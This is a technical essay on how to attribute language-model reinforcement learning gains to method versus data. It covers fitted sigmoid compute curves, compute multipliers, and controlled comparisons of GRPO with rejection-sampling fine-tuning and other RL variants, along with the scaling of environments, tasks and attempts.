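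r(C) = r0 + (A − r0) ÷ (1 + (Cmid ÷ C)^B)

Here r(C) is the share of test answers that are correct after C GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, and r0 is the share at the start. A is the ceiling, which the score approaches as training continues. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B is how steeply the score climbs around that point. A larger B raises the score past the half-way point but lowers it before then, so speed depends on both B and Cmid. Khatri and colleagues treat a larger B as greater efficiency, which is true only past the half-way point.

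Most of the experiments used an 8-billion-parameter model and a public set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. The team kept 1,000 problems out of training and had the model answer each of them 16 times every 100 training steps. They usually left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when scores rise less regularly, and fitted the curve's ceiling, half-way point and steepness to the rest.

In the longest run, a curve fitted up to 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000 and gave a ceiling of 0.645. A power law, which researchers usually fit to pretraining, gave a ceiling of 1.0 on the same stretch of data. A ceiling of 1.0 would mean that the model eventually solved every problem, but it levelled off near 0.65. Three repeats of one recipe gave ceilings within 0.015 of each other, so the team treats differences of less than 0.02 as noise.

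### Which choices moved the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues tested each design choice twice. They first changed one thing at a time in an early baseline similar to GRPO, in runs of about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. They then combined the best settings into a recipe called ScaleRL and removed one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. The results differ considerably:

| Design choice | Changed alone in the early baseline | Removed from the finished recipe |
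|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 | Ceiling about the same |
| CISPO, a loss that caps the weight of each token, in place of DAPO, a variant of GRPO | Much higher ceiling | Ceiling about the same, steepness fell from 2.01 to 1.77 |
| Ignoring prompts whose answers all got the same reward | Higher ceiling | Ceiling about the same |
| Sending each model update straight to the machines that write answers | Similar ceiling, much faster | Ceiling about the same |
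| Different ways of scaling the advantages | Little difference | Ceiling about the same |
| Dropping prompts once the model solves at least 90% of its attempts | Higher ceiling | Not among the seven variants described |

The first column suggests that method can move the ceiling a long way. In the second, all the ceilings are within the 0.02 margin and the choices mainly affect speed. The arithmetic fix shows why the columns differ. It corrected small numerical mismatches between the software that writes answers and the software that trains on them, which had been damaging the baseline. Once the recipe included the other improvements, the 8-billion-parameter model no longer needed the fix much, but removing it did hurt a larger model, Llama 4 Scout. So the gain attributed to a method depends on the rest of the recipe and the size of the model.

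The short runs also make the first column less certain. The baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours because too many of its answers hit the length limit, so some of those ceilings are extrapolations from runs that could not have continued much further. Khatri and colleagues say in their abstract that the curriculum and the off-policy algorithm, which decides how out of date the model writing the answers may be, mainly affect efficiency. But they found a higher ceiling when they dropped easy prompts, and they say in an appendix that the off-policy algorithm moves the ceiling too.

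Dropping easy prompts is also on the border between data and method. Its contribution to the final ceiling is unknown because all seven variants of the finished recipe include it.

Larger changes to the setup had a clearer effect on the finished recipe's ceiling. It rose from 0.610 to 0.645 when the maximum answer length increased from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, and by the same amount when each update used 2,048 answers instead of 768. With Llama 4 Scout as the base model, it reached 0.710. Increasing the number of answers per prompt from 8 to 32, with the total held fixed, made little difference.

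These results don't support a rule that data always sets the ceiling and method always sets the speed, so a fitted curve can't by itself divide the credit between them. In the comparisons of loss functions and arithmetic, the ceiling sometimes moved even though the training data stayed the same. Khatri and colleagues write their equation for a fixed model and fixed training data, so it describes how a run scales but can't show on its own which ingredient caused an improvement.

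### A worked example

Suppose an old recipe starts at 0.20, has a steepness of 1 and a half-way point of 10,000 GPU-hours, and approaches a ceiling of 0.60. A new recipe differs only in its ceiling, which is 0.70. At 30,000 GPU-hours, each recipe has made three quarters of its possible gain. The new one has therefore gained 0.375 and scores 0.575. To gain 0.375, the old recipe would have to achieve almost 94% of its possible 0.40, which takes 150,000 GPU-hours. The multiplier is 150,000 ÷ 30,000 = 5. The same calculation at other budgets gives:

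| GPU-hours | Old recipe | New recipe | Gap in points | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.236 | 0.245 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.400 | 0.450 | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| 20,000 | 0.467 | 0.533 | 6.7 | 2.5 |
| 30,000 | 0.500 | 0.575 | 7.5 | 5 |
| 40,000 | 0.520 | 0.600 | 8.0 | Infinite |
| 100,000 | 0.564 | 0.655 | 9.1 | Infinite |

In this example, the multiplier equals 50,000 ÷ (40,000 − C). From 40,000 GPU-hours on, the new recipe scores at least 0.60. The old recipe approaches that score but never reaches it, so no amount of extra compute would close the gap. As C rises from 30,000 to 40,000 GPU-hours, the multiplier grows from 5 without bound, while the score gap grows by only half a point.

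Quoted alone, the multiplier of 5 would overstate the gain at 1,000 GPU-hours and understate it at 100,000. At 1,000 GPU-hours, it would imply that the new recipe matches the old one at 5,000 and scores 0.333, but the actual score is 0.245. At 100,000 GPU-hours, it would imply a score of 0.592, but the actual score is 0.655. Even at 30,000 GPU-hours, the gain could also be described as a factor of 2, because the new recipe needs only 15,000 GPU-hours to match the old one's score at 30,000. Davidson and colleagues noted that these two definitions disagree whenever the gain varies with scale.

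A single multiplier is accurate when two recipes have the same start, ceiling and steepness and differ only in their half-way points. Suppose a third recipe keeps the old ceiling of 0.60 but reaches its half-way point at 5,000 GPU-hours. Its multiplier is 2 at every budget. At 10,000 GPU-hours it scores 0.467, while the recipe with the higher ceiling scores 0.450. Both score 0.500 at 15,000 GPU-hours, and at 100,000 the third recipe scores 0.581 and the other 0.655.

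If the higher ceiling came from new prompts and the extra speed from a new update rule, the update rule would matter more at 10,000 GPU-hours and the prompts would matter more at 100,000. Companies that tested both changes at these two budgets would therefore reach different conclusions about whether the method or the data mattered more.

The pattern was similar in the ScaleRL experiments. With 768 answers per update, the recipe made half of its possible gain in about 2,500 GPU-hours. With 2,048, it needed about 10,900, by which time the smaller version had made roughly 94% of its possible gain. But the larger version's fitted ceiling was higher by 0.035. If that difference is real, its multiplier over the smaller version starts below 1 and has no upper limit.

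A multiplier also needs a label that identifies the compute it multiplies. The reinforcement learning run for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. Using five times as much compute for that run would add 15% of the pretraining compute, whereas a compute-equivalent gain of five corresponds to adding 400%. Forecasters who build yearly rates from multipliers can easily confuse these two kinds.

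Reading compute ratios off a published chart is even harder. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (Epoch AI, 2026) discusses Toby Ord's attempt, which compared two panels of OpenAI's chart for its o1 model. A hundredfold increase in the compute used to answer questions raised the score on a competition mathematics test from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord concluded that matching the first improvement would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute.

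Epoch AI replied that the chart has no numbers on its compute axis and few data points, and that ScaleRL's slope is more than twice GRPO's on comparable tests. The slope enters the calculation as an exponent, so doubling it would cut Ord's 10,000 to 100. Epoch AI expects the slope has improved since o1, largely through better and more varied tasks and environments, which it counts as algorithmic progress. Under the three-term convention, much of that improvement would count as data.

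### How reliable a fitted ceiling is

Ceilings describe the worked example best, but real runs rarely last long enough to show a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted two curves to reinforcement learning runs with a 14-billion-parameter model, one that levels off and one that rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Both fitted the observed range well, even though the linear one has no ceiling. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), only the smallest models, with 20 million parameters, produced enough data to determine the full curve. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), which applies the same curve to a system that trains on problems it generates, treats fitted ceilings as a supplement to long runs because nobody can observe the true ones.

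The same caution applies to claims that more data raises the ceiling. *CUA-Gym* (2026) trained one model on 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 computer-use tasks and got clearly separate curves, but the curve for the largest set showed no sign of levelling off by the end of training, so its measured final height doesn't establish its ceiling.

The base model affects the ceiling as well. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, models that had predicted text better in pretraining scored higher after reinforcement learning, and the correlation grew stronger as training continued. If a company applies new post-training data and methods to a better base model, part of the higher ceiling may come from pretraining.

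The measured gain also depends on the test questions. Khatri and colleagues tested on problems held out from their training collection, which gives smooth curves that are easy to extrapolate. A developer who switches to a different collection and holds out 1,000 of its problems has changed the test along with the data, so the two ceilings are no longer comparable. A separate test that favours neither collection avoids this, but its scores can diverge from the held-out ones. In the ScaleRL experiments, runs with small batches stopped improving on outside benchmarks while their held-out scores were still rising, so their fitted ceilings would have overestimated performance on mathematics in general.

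## Changing the method while the data stays fixed

To measure what a new method adds, a developer trains the same base model on the same data with the old method and with the new one. The prompts, the verifier, the token cap (the longest answer the model may write), the number of sampled answers and the test all stay the same. Each method needs several runs with different random seeds, because two runs of one recipe rarely end at the same score. Each also needs a reasonable hyperparameter search. Any remaining gap is due to the method, at least for that model, data and budget.

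Chaudhry's comparison of GRPO and RFT follows this plan closely. The base model was Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and training used LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Each counting problem applies a few operations to a range of integers. For example, one problem is to take the integers from 3 to 51, keep those divisible by 8, square them, reverse their digits and find the median. The answer is always a single integer, so a program can check it exactly.

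### What an experimenter can match

These are the budgets for one run of each method on the 100 problems of mixed difficulty:

| | RFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 100 | 100 |
| Sampled answers | 19,200 | 19,200 |
| Answers used in training | 7,961 | 19,200 |
| Tokens in training | 15.9 million | 23.0 million |
| Updates to the model | 1,992 | 300 |

The last three rows differ because the methods work differently. GRPO needs 64 fresh answers for every update, so giving it 1,992 updates would take about 127,000 sampled answers. Cutting RFT to 300 updates of 16 examples each would cover only 4,800 of its 7,961 correct answers. RFT also can't use the wrong answers, because by definition it trains only on correct ones. Chaudhry deliberately kept these differences because they are part of what the experiment compares.

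Methods that use the same number of sampled answers can still use different amounts of compute. On the mixed problems, training took 27.1 GPU-hours for GRPO and 7.0 for RFT, not counting RFT's earlier sampling. On a set of easy problems, RFT used more, 21.3 GPU-hours to GRPO's 15.5, because it had far more correct answers to train on and went over them eight times instead of four.

Using the same setting for both methods can still favour one. GRPO made the model write longer answers, and the verifier scored any answer that reached the cap of 4,352 tokens as wrong, so the cap penalised GRPO more than RFT.

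### GRPO against RFT on three sets of problems

Chaudhry used three sets of problems. The easy set had 100 problems that the base model solved in at least six of eight attempts. The mixed set had 33 easy, 33 medium and 34 hard problems. The curated set kept the 73 mixed problems that the base model had solved at least once but not every time, the ones GRPO can learn from. Chaudhry ran each method on each set with three seeds.

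Before the first training run, in September 2026, Chaudhry registered the hypotheses, the predictions and a rule for when a difference would count. The difference had to exceed twice the spread between seeds on 300 test problems and be in the same direction on 200 harder problems with wider ranges and more steps. The table gives the percentage of the 300 test problems solved, averaged over the seeds. The base model solved 67.3%.

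| Training problems | RFT | GRPO | GRPO's lead | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9 | 74.3 | 8.4 | 4.8 to 12.1 |
| Mixed | 69.6 | 78.8 | 9.2 | 4.8 to 13.7 |
| Curated | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 | 6.7 to 15.1 |

All three leads satisfy the rule, but Chaudhry had registered only the comparison on curated problems and added the other two after seeing the test results. The added comparisons are useful because RFT had 14,016 sampled answers for the 73 curated problems and GRPO had 19,200. On the easy and mixed problems, both methods had the same number of sampled answers and GRPO still led by 8 to 9 points, so the extra samples probably don't explain its lead on the curated problems.

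The token cap doesn't explain GRPO's lead either, at least on the main test. Even if every RFT answer that hit the cap had been right and every such GRPO answer wrong, GRPO would still lead by 6.0 to 7.8 points, depending on the problem set. The result is less clear on the harder test, where GRPO led by 3.0 to 8.3 points but 20–55% of its answers hit the cap. Chaudhry draws no conclusion from those scores. When Chaudhry later doubled the cap at test time for the models trained on curated problems, GRPO's lead grew to 15.0 points on the main test and 11.5 on the harder one.

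A more serious weakness is that RFT hardly improved the model. On the curated problems it finished slightly below the base model, so GRPO's 10.9-point lead over RFT is about the same as its 10.5-point gain over the base model. Chaudhry concludes only that GRPO beat this RFT recipe at this budget, not that it beats filtered fine-tuning in general.

Poor tuning of RFT is an unlikely cause. Chaudhry tried nine combinations of learning rate and training length for RFT on each problem set, 27 runs in total, and kept the one that did best on 100 separate validation problems. GRPO ran with a single recipe, taken almost unchanged from earlier work by Bauer and colleagues. This difference in tuning favours RFT, although they had already used the GRPO recipe on the same kind of counting problem.

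The tuning runs also show how easily a careless baseline can exaggerate a method's advantage. On the mixed problems, RFT's validation scores ranged from 57% to 67% depending on the settings, a spread as wide as GRPO's lead. An early version of the recipe also failed to train the model on the marker that ends an answer, and up to 36% of validation answers in the first sweep hit the cap. Chaudhry noticed the error and restarted the sweep; otherwise, it would have looked like an advantage of GRPO.

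Most of GRPO's gain on the mixed and curated sets came from hard problems. The base model solved 29% of the hard test problems, the RFT models 23% to 30%, and the GRPO models 41% to 58%. RFT sampled every problem equally often, which left it few correct answers to the hard ones to learn from. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) criticises equal sampling for the same reason. Chaudhry suggests that limiting the number of answers kept per problem, or balancing them across difficulty levels, might narrow the gap, but did not have the compute to test it.

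GRPO made the model more reliable without widening the range of problems it could solve. With random sampling, GRPO raised the success rate per attempt from 42.5% to between 70% and 77%. But given 64 attempts at each of 100 test problems, the base model solved 98, and the GRPO models solved slightly fewer.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found something similar in *Select and Improve*. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on worked solutions to an artificial arithmetic task, then trained it with GRPO. Models that had seen only one solution strategy levelled off at about 50% or 60% accuracy, while models that had seen two reached at least 95% by learning which strategy suited each problem. The researchers saw no new strategies emerge during reinforcement learning. The gain from GRPO therefore depended on which strategies the earlier data had taught, so comparing methods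 on one base model shows their effects only for that model.

### Sampling again from the improving model

To see how much GRPO gains from sampling the current model instead of the base model, Chaudhry ran three rounds of RFT on the curated problems. Each round used 64 answers per problem, and the second and third rounds sampled from the model the previous round produced.

Repeated RFT scored 70.1%, which is 3.2 points above basic RFT and 7.7 below GRPO. Sampling from a better model therefore recovers roughly 30% of GRPO's lead over basic RFT. The remaining 70% is the combined effect of learning from wrong answers, comparing answers within a group, refreshing the samples 300 times instead of three, using a higher learning rate and sampling more answers.

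Even the 30% is uncertain, because repeated RFT also made more updates and trained on more answers than basic RFT. When Chaudhry tested the same model on different machines, its score also varied by up to 2.3 points, not much less than 3.2 points.

### Rewards that ignore correctness

Two further runs tested whether GRPO needs a verifier that checks the answer. They used the same mixed problems, recipe and seed as one of the ordinary GRPO runs and changed only the reward. In one, a simulated coin toss decided whether each answer received a reward. The other rewarded any answer that stated a final result within the token cap, whether or not the result was correct.

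| Reward | Test problems solved (%) | Success rate per random attempt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 67.3 | 42.5 |
| Coin toss | 47.7 | 33.6 |
| Stating a final answer | 63.7 | 60.3 |
| Correct answer | 78.7 | 77.1 (mean of three seeds) |

The first column of scores is for answers in which the model always picks its most probable next token. By that measure, only the correctness reward helped. The coin toss made the model much worse, so in this experiment GRPO's gain did not come just from practice at writing answers. (Whether random rewards can help other models is a matter of wider dispute.)

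In the second column, rewarding the format alone raised the success rate per attempt by almost 18 points, more than any version of RFT did. Some of RFT's apparent gain in that column could therefore have come from the model learning to finish its answers properly. Rewarding the format alone also worked about as well as GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems not used in training. The base model solved 88.0% of them, the GRPO models 92.7–93.3%, and the format-only model 93.2%. The GSM8K results alone therefore provide no evidence that checking the answers mattered.

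Each of these two runs used a single seed. All of Chaudhry's results come from one family of synthetic problems and one small model, trained with LoRA. The experiment took 252.7 GPU-hours, which Chaudhry chose to use for repeated seeds, tuning and controls instead of a second task.

### Does GRPO win because it filters the data?

GRPO filters its data by learning nothing from groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. How often that happens depends on how likely the model is to solve the problem. If it succeeds with probability p, a group of eight gives no signal with probability

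p^8 + (1 − p)^8

If the model solves a problem half the time, the chance that eight sampled answers are all correct or all wrong, which leaves every advantage at zero, is less than 1%. The chance rises to 10% at a success rate of one in four, 43% at one in ten and 85% at one in fifty. It is also 43% at nine in ten and 85% at 49 in fifty. Groups with mixed results also carry different weights. The absolute advantages in a group of eight sum to 8 when four answers are correct but only 5.3 when one is.

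The filter discards more groups as the model learns. On the mixed problems, 26–29% of groups gave no signal in the first 25 updates, and 61–70% gave none in the last 25. By then, about two thirds of GRPO's sampled answers were on problems from which it learned nothing. Even so, when Chaudhry trained it on the curated set, it finished within a point of its score on the mixed set, so it did not need curated problems.

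Some researchers think this filter is the main reason why reinforcement learning beats fine-tuning. If they are right, the gap comes largely from the data, and a developer could close it by filtering the data used for fine-tuning. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, make this case for models that work with both images and text. They had a model attempt each training example eight times and called the example easy if every attempt succeeded, hard if every one failed and medium otherwise. Then they fine-tuned the model separately on the correct labels for each group. With a 7-billion-parameter model, training on hard examples raised accuracy on ordinary photographs by 7 points but cut it by 14 points on artistic renditions of the same objects.

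Next they removed the hard examples and compared the result with GRPO on the full set. These are averages over four tests that differed from the training data:

| Training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on everything | 56.5 | 57.6 |
| GRPO on everything | 58.3 | 59.5 |
| Fine-tuning on medium examples | 59.0 | 60.4 |
| Fine-tuning on easy and medium examples | 59.4 | 62.1 |

Fine-tuning on filtered data was also three to five times as fast as GRPO, including the time to sort the examples. These results show that filtering can be worth as much as the change of method, though not in every setting. When Lu and colleagues updated all the weights of the 3B model instead of using LoRA, GRPO beat fine-tuning on medium examples by more than 5 points on the artistic renditions. GRPO's own filter may not be ideal, because it ignores easy examples, and keeping them gave the best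 scores.

Chaudhry's curated set directly tested this idea, since it used the same rule as the medium group. The registered prediction was that curation would recover most of GRPO's 8.2-point advantage over RFT on the mixed problems. Curation recovered none of it, and RFT scored 2.7 points lower on the curated problems than on the mixed ones. That drop is close enough to the variation between machines that Chaudhry concludes only that curation didn't help.

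The two experiments filtered out different things, which may be why their results differ. Lu and colleagues removed hard examples whose correct labels the model could not produce, and these had caused the largest updates. RFT never trains on such examples, because it has no correct answer to keep when the model always fails a problem. So RFT already did the filtering that mattered most in the image experiments. Curation removed seven problems that the base model had solved on all eight attempts and twenty that it had failed on all eight.

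Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, also emphasize sample selection, but their evidence comes from mathematics and from models that learn from their own answers. They compared GRPO with RAFT, an online form of RFT that samples new answers from the current model in every round. They also tested RAFT++, which corrects for changes in the model between sampling an answer and training on it, and limits the size of each update. They took problems for all three methods from the same collection of about 860,000 and tuned each method separately. A 7-billion-parameter model's average score on three mathematics tests rose from 23.6% to 52.3% with RAFT, 56.1% with RAFT++ and 56.3% with GRPO.

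RAFT++ learned faster at first, but GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues found that training only on correct answers quickly made the model's output less varied, which left the model with fewer new approaches to try. Training on wrong answers as well seems to slow this loss of variety. Chaudhry cites Zhu and colleagues (2025), who found that penalising wrong answers alone often matched GRPO.

To find out what makes GRPO work, Xiong and colleagues started from Reinforce, a simpler method that rewards a correct answer with +1 and a wrong one with −1, and added GRPO's features one at a time. Removing groups in which every answer was wrong improved training reward the most. In plain Reinforce, such a group lowers the probability of every answer in it but provides no example of a correct one. Removing groups in which every answer was right helped little, as did dividing by the standard deviation.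 They conclude that GRPO's main strength comes from filtering out the groups with only wrong answers.

One of Xiong and colleagues' own results fits this conclusion poorly. When they only subtracted the group's average reward, the training reward did not improve. But subtracting the average gives every answer in an all-wrong group a weight of zero, so this variant filters out the same groups. They attribute the poor result to instability, which may be right, but then the filter can't fully explain GRPO's success.

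Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) reach a similar position through theory in *RL in Name Only?*. They argue that the usual assumptions about how language models generate text reduce GRPO's objective to repeated fine-tuning on filtered samples from the current model. In their experiments, this fine-tuning did about as well as GRPO on GSM8K and on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. However, their version also learns from wrong answers, so it keeps much of what Chaudhry's RFT lacks. Their work therefore supports the view that GRPO and fine-tuning are closely related, but it doesn't support the claim that better-chosen data would be enough for basic RFT to catch up.

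Chaudhry's results are compatible with those of Xiong and Samineni and their colleagues, because their filtered methods resampled from the current model throughout, while Chaudhry's basic RFT sampled once. In Chaudhry's experiment, GRPO led basic RFT by 10.9 points and repeated RFT by 7.7. Xiong and colleagues measured leads of 4.0 points over RAFT and 0.2 over RAFT++. These numbers come from different models and tests, so they don't establish a trend, but they suggest that where the answers come from matters more than which prompts the developer removes. Chaudhry did not test an RFT that resampled at every step on the same 100 problems, which would resolve much of the uncertainty.

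Lu and colleagues report one result that doesn't fit. In a separate experiment on reasoning about pictures, they trained models on their own correct answers, as RFT does, and compared them with models trained with GRPO. Averaged over six tests, GRPO led by 0.5 points with the 3B model and trailed by 0.1 with the 7B model. Their table leaves out the scores before this training, so the similar results could mean that the methods are equally good or that neither improved the models much.

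### Variants of reinforcement learning

The choice between RFT and GRPO can make a difference of 10 points or none. The choice among reinforcement learning methods might matter less, since they have more in common. GRPO is a variant of proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the expected reward, and judges the model's output against that prediction. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead of a critic. DAPO modifies GRPO by, among other changes, giving long answers more weight and replacing groups that give no signal with new ones.

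Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on the Countdown game with each method and then tested it on four general benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Base | PPO | GRPO | DAPO without replacement of groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 48.4 | 50.3 | 50.8 | 53.3 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 23.3 | 25.1 | 24.7 | 25.4 |
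| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 35.3 | 36.8 | 36.9 | 36.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 25.8 | 27.1 | 28.2 | 30.0 |

The methods score within about 3 points of one another, and within 1 point on two of the benchmarks. But the gain over the base model is also small, because training on Countdown transfers only a little to these tests. On GSM8K, DAPO gained 4.9 points over the base model, more than double PPO's gain of 1.9.

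The version of DAPO in the table omits the step that discards and replaces groups, an explicit form of GRPO's filter. With that step included, accuracy stopped improving after about 75 updates, and each update took over 25% longer. This is further evidence that filtering doesn't explain everything, although DAPO's own ablation found a gain from the step. Lian suggests that discarding groups of good answers can push an already strong model towards worse answers.

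Lian also found that a method's settings can matter a good deal. GRPO often includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. In Lian's experiments, GRPO worked best with a penalty weight of 0.0075 to 0.01, and accuracy fell markedly at 0.04, the weight *DeepSeekMath* used with a larger model. A comparison that copied the published value would have made GRPO look worse than it is.

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentGym-RL*, found much larger gaps. They trained models to act over many steps in a crafting game (TextCraft), in a simulated grid of rooms (BabyAI) and as search agents. They compared GRPO with REINFORCE++, which also does without a critic but scales rewards across a batch of different prompts instead of within a group. These are the percentages of tasks completed:

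| Model and method | TextCraft | BabyAI | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, before training | 14.0 | 52.2 | 13.5 |
| 3B, REINFORCE++ | 28.0 | 70.0 | 13.3 |
| 3B, GRPO | 75.0 | 93.3 | 25.8 |
| 7B, before training | 42.0 | 66.7 | 18.8 |
| 7B, REINFORCE++ | 73.0 | 84.4 | 24.0 |
| 7B, GRPO | 83.0 | 92.2 | 34.0 |

With GRPO, the 3B model did better on all three than the 7B model did with REINFORCE++. Xi and colleagues attribute this to REINFORCE++ learning from the outcome of a whole episode, a noisy signal when success depends on many steps, while GRPO, they say, compares actions with a learned baseline. However, GRPO has no learned baseline, and its reward also comes at the end of the episode. Comparing attempts at the same task may well give a cleaner signal than comparing attempts at different tasks, but the experiment doesn't isolate that effect.

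Xi and colleagues don't report how much scores vary between seeds. They also give GRPO's 7B score on TextCraft as 83 in this comparison but 89 in their main results, so the gap there could be 10 or 16 points.

The experiments described so far give these gaps, in percentage points:

| Experiment | Between reinforcement learning methods | GRPO's lead over filtered fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Chaudhry, 4B | Not tested | 8.4 to 10.9 over basic RFT, 7.7 over repeated RFT |
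| Lu and colleagues, 3B and 7B, picture reasoning | Not tested | 0.5 and −0.1 |
| Xiong and colleagues, 7B | GRPO over PPO: 3.8 | 4.0 over RAFT, 0.2 over RAFT++ |
| Xiong and colleagues, 3B | GRPO over PPO: 1.5 | 2.5 over RAFT, 0.8 over RAFT++ |
| Lian, 1.5B | PPO, GRPO and DAPO: 0.1 to 3.0 | Not tested |
| Xi and colleagues, 3B | GRPO over REINFORCE++: 12.5 to 47 | Not tested |
| Xi and colleagues, 7B | GRPO over REINFORCE++: 7.8 to 10 | Not tested |

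Gaps between variants of reinforcement learning are not reliably smaller than gaps between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. In the one study that measured both, the two gaps were about the same size. Xiong and colleagues found that RAFT, a fine-tuning method, almost matched PPO and that RAFT++ beat it.

Some of these gaps arise because the losing method didn't improve the model. Basic RFT left Chaudhry's model about where it started, and REINFORCE++ left the 3B search agent at 13.3%, no better than before training. The 12.5-point gap on search tasks is therefore GRPO's entire gain from training, rather than the gain from adding a better update rule to a recipe that already worked. In the two largest gaps, the losing method did work. REINFORCE++ raised the 3B model's score by 14 points on TextCraft and by almost 18 on BabyAI, but GRPO still finished 47 and 23 points ahead.

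## Changing the data while the method stays fixed

To measure what new data adds, a developer keeps the base model, update rule, hyperparameters and compute the same and trains one model on each of two datasets that differ in one property. The property may be the source of the examples, their difficulty, the number of tasks or the number of environments. The developer then evaluates both models on the same test, which should not favour either dataset. Any difference in their scores is due to the data, at least for that method and budget.

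Chaudhry's counting experiment used the same GRPO recipe on every set of problems. The model solved 74.3% of the test after training on easy problems and 78.8% after training on mixed ones. This 4.5-point gain from changing the problems is about half of GRPO's lead over RFT.

When the amount of data changes but compute stays fixed, the amount of training on each part of the data changes too. Suppose every run uses 7,680 training samples. A run with 20 environments gets 384 samples per environment, but a run with 160 gets only 48. If the larger set does worse, the environments may interfere with one another, or the model may have had too little training in each. The developer could instead give every environment 256 samples, but then the run with 160 uses eight times as much compute as the run with 20. The first design measures how best to use a fixed compute budget, and the second measures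 whether more data helps when the developer is willing to increase compute to match.

Hyperparameters tuned on the old data, such as the learning rate, may favor that data. Tuning them separately for each dataset avoids this, but then the measured difference includes the effect of any hyperparameter changes as well as the data.

### Environments, tasks and attempts

In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained open models as agents and separately varied the number of environments (counted as data here, though conventions differ), the number of tasks, such as mathematics problems or bug reports, and the number of attempts the model makes at each pairing of a task with an environment. They chose their hyperparameters once and reused them throughout, so that differences in tuning would not be mistaken for effects of the data.

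They needed a quantity that behaves like the loss in pretraining, and took the negative logarithm of the success rate on a held-out test:

L = −ln(success rate)

A model that solves every task has a loss of 0. A success rate of 50% gives 0.69, and 30% gives 1.20. Because it comes from a fixed test, it stays comparable when the training data change. They then fitted this curve to each sweep:

L(D) = K × D^(−α) + L∞

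D is the number of environments, tasks or attempts. L∞ is the loss that remains however large D gets. The loss above L∞ is the reducible loss. K sets its size, and the exponent α determines how quickly it shrinks as D grows.

In their main sweeps, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems that it could use a Python tool to solve. They varied the number of environments from 8 to 256, tasks from 320 to 10,240, and attempts from 1 to 32, testing six values of each with three seeds per value. While one quantity varied, the other two stayed at 256 environments, 10,240 tasks or 8 attempts. Every run made 1,000 GRPO updates, and the number of generated tokens stayed within 4% across the environment and task sweeps.

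The fitted exponents were 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for attempts. The last column below applies them to a model that starts at 30% success, using the floor of 0.10 that He and colleagues fitted.

| What doubles | Exponent | Cut in reducible loss | Increase needed to halve the reducible loss | Success rate after one doubling, from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 25% | 5.4-fold | 39% |
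| Tasks | 0.26 | 16% | 14-fold | 36% |
| Attempts | 0.11 | 7% | About 550-fold | 33% |

If these numbers hold, sampling more attempts at the same tasks in the same environments is the least useful way to add data. The comparison also favoured attempts, because more attempts mean more tokens. When the team equalised tokens or total compute, the exponent for attempts fell to 0.07 or 0.08, while the other two barely changed.

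Dividing a fixed budget differently among tasks, environments and attempts can have a large effect. Two GRPO runs on Qwen3-8B used the same total tokens and training compute but divided their budget differently, and their success rates differed by 14 points. The runs also differed in how much feedback the reward gave along the way, so the 14-point gap is not purely an effect of the split.

He and colleagues also used their curves to plan a larger run with a 14-billion-parameter model, 500 environments, 9,800 tasks and 30 attempts. They predicted 51.7% success and got 51.3%. Spending the same compute mostly on attempts gave 42.9%. By their definition, that alternative also keeps the model small, so model size may explain some of the gap.

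### A problem with the exponents

Before the sweeps, the team ran a calibration to choose the values at which to hold the other two quantities. Its results for Qwen3-8B conflict with the exponents. These are the success rates when one quantity is at a quarter, a half, one and two times its chosen value:

| Quantity (chosen value) | Quarter | Half | Chosen | Double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environments (256) | 28.1 | 30.4 | 31.2 | 31.5 |
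| Tasks (10,240) | 27.9 | 29.8 | 30.9 | 31.2 |
| Attempts (8) | 25.4 | 28.6 | 30.6 | 31.0 |

An exponent of 0.41 implies that doubling the environments from 256 to 512 should raise success from 31% to about 41%, but it rose by only 0.3 points. Over the three doublings in the table, the reducible loss fell by about 7%, 2% and 1%, far less than the 25% per doubling that the exponent implies.

A different floor would not fix this. With an exponent of 0.41, each doubling should reduce the loss by about three quarters as much as the previous one, whatever the floor is, but in the calibration it reduced the loss by only about a third as much. The team also has a combined formula with a separate term for each quantity, so doubling the environments shrinks only part of the reducible loss. With their published constants, that formula predicts a rise to about 34%, still a much larger increase than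 the 0.3 points they measured.

Even the order of importance of the three quantities is in doubt. He and colleagues claim only that environments matter more than tasks and tasks more than attempts, not that the exact exponents are right, and they report this order in 21 combinations of model, algorithm and type of task. But in the calibration, quadrupling each quantity to its chosen value gained 3.1 points for environments, 3.0 for tasks and 5.2 for attempts. The extra attempts used more compute, which explains part of their advantage but not why tasks gained almost as much as environments.

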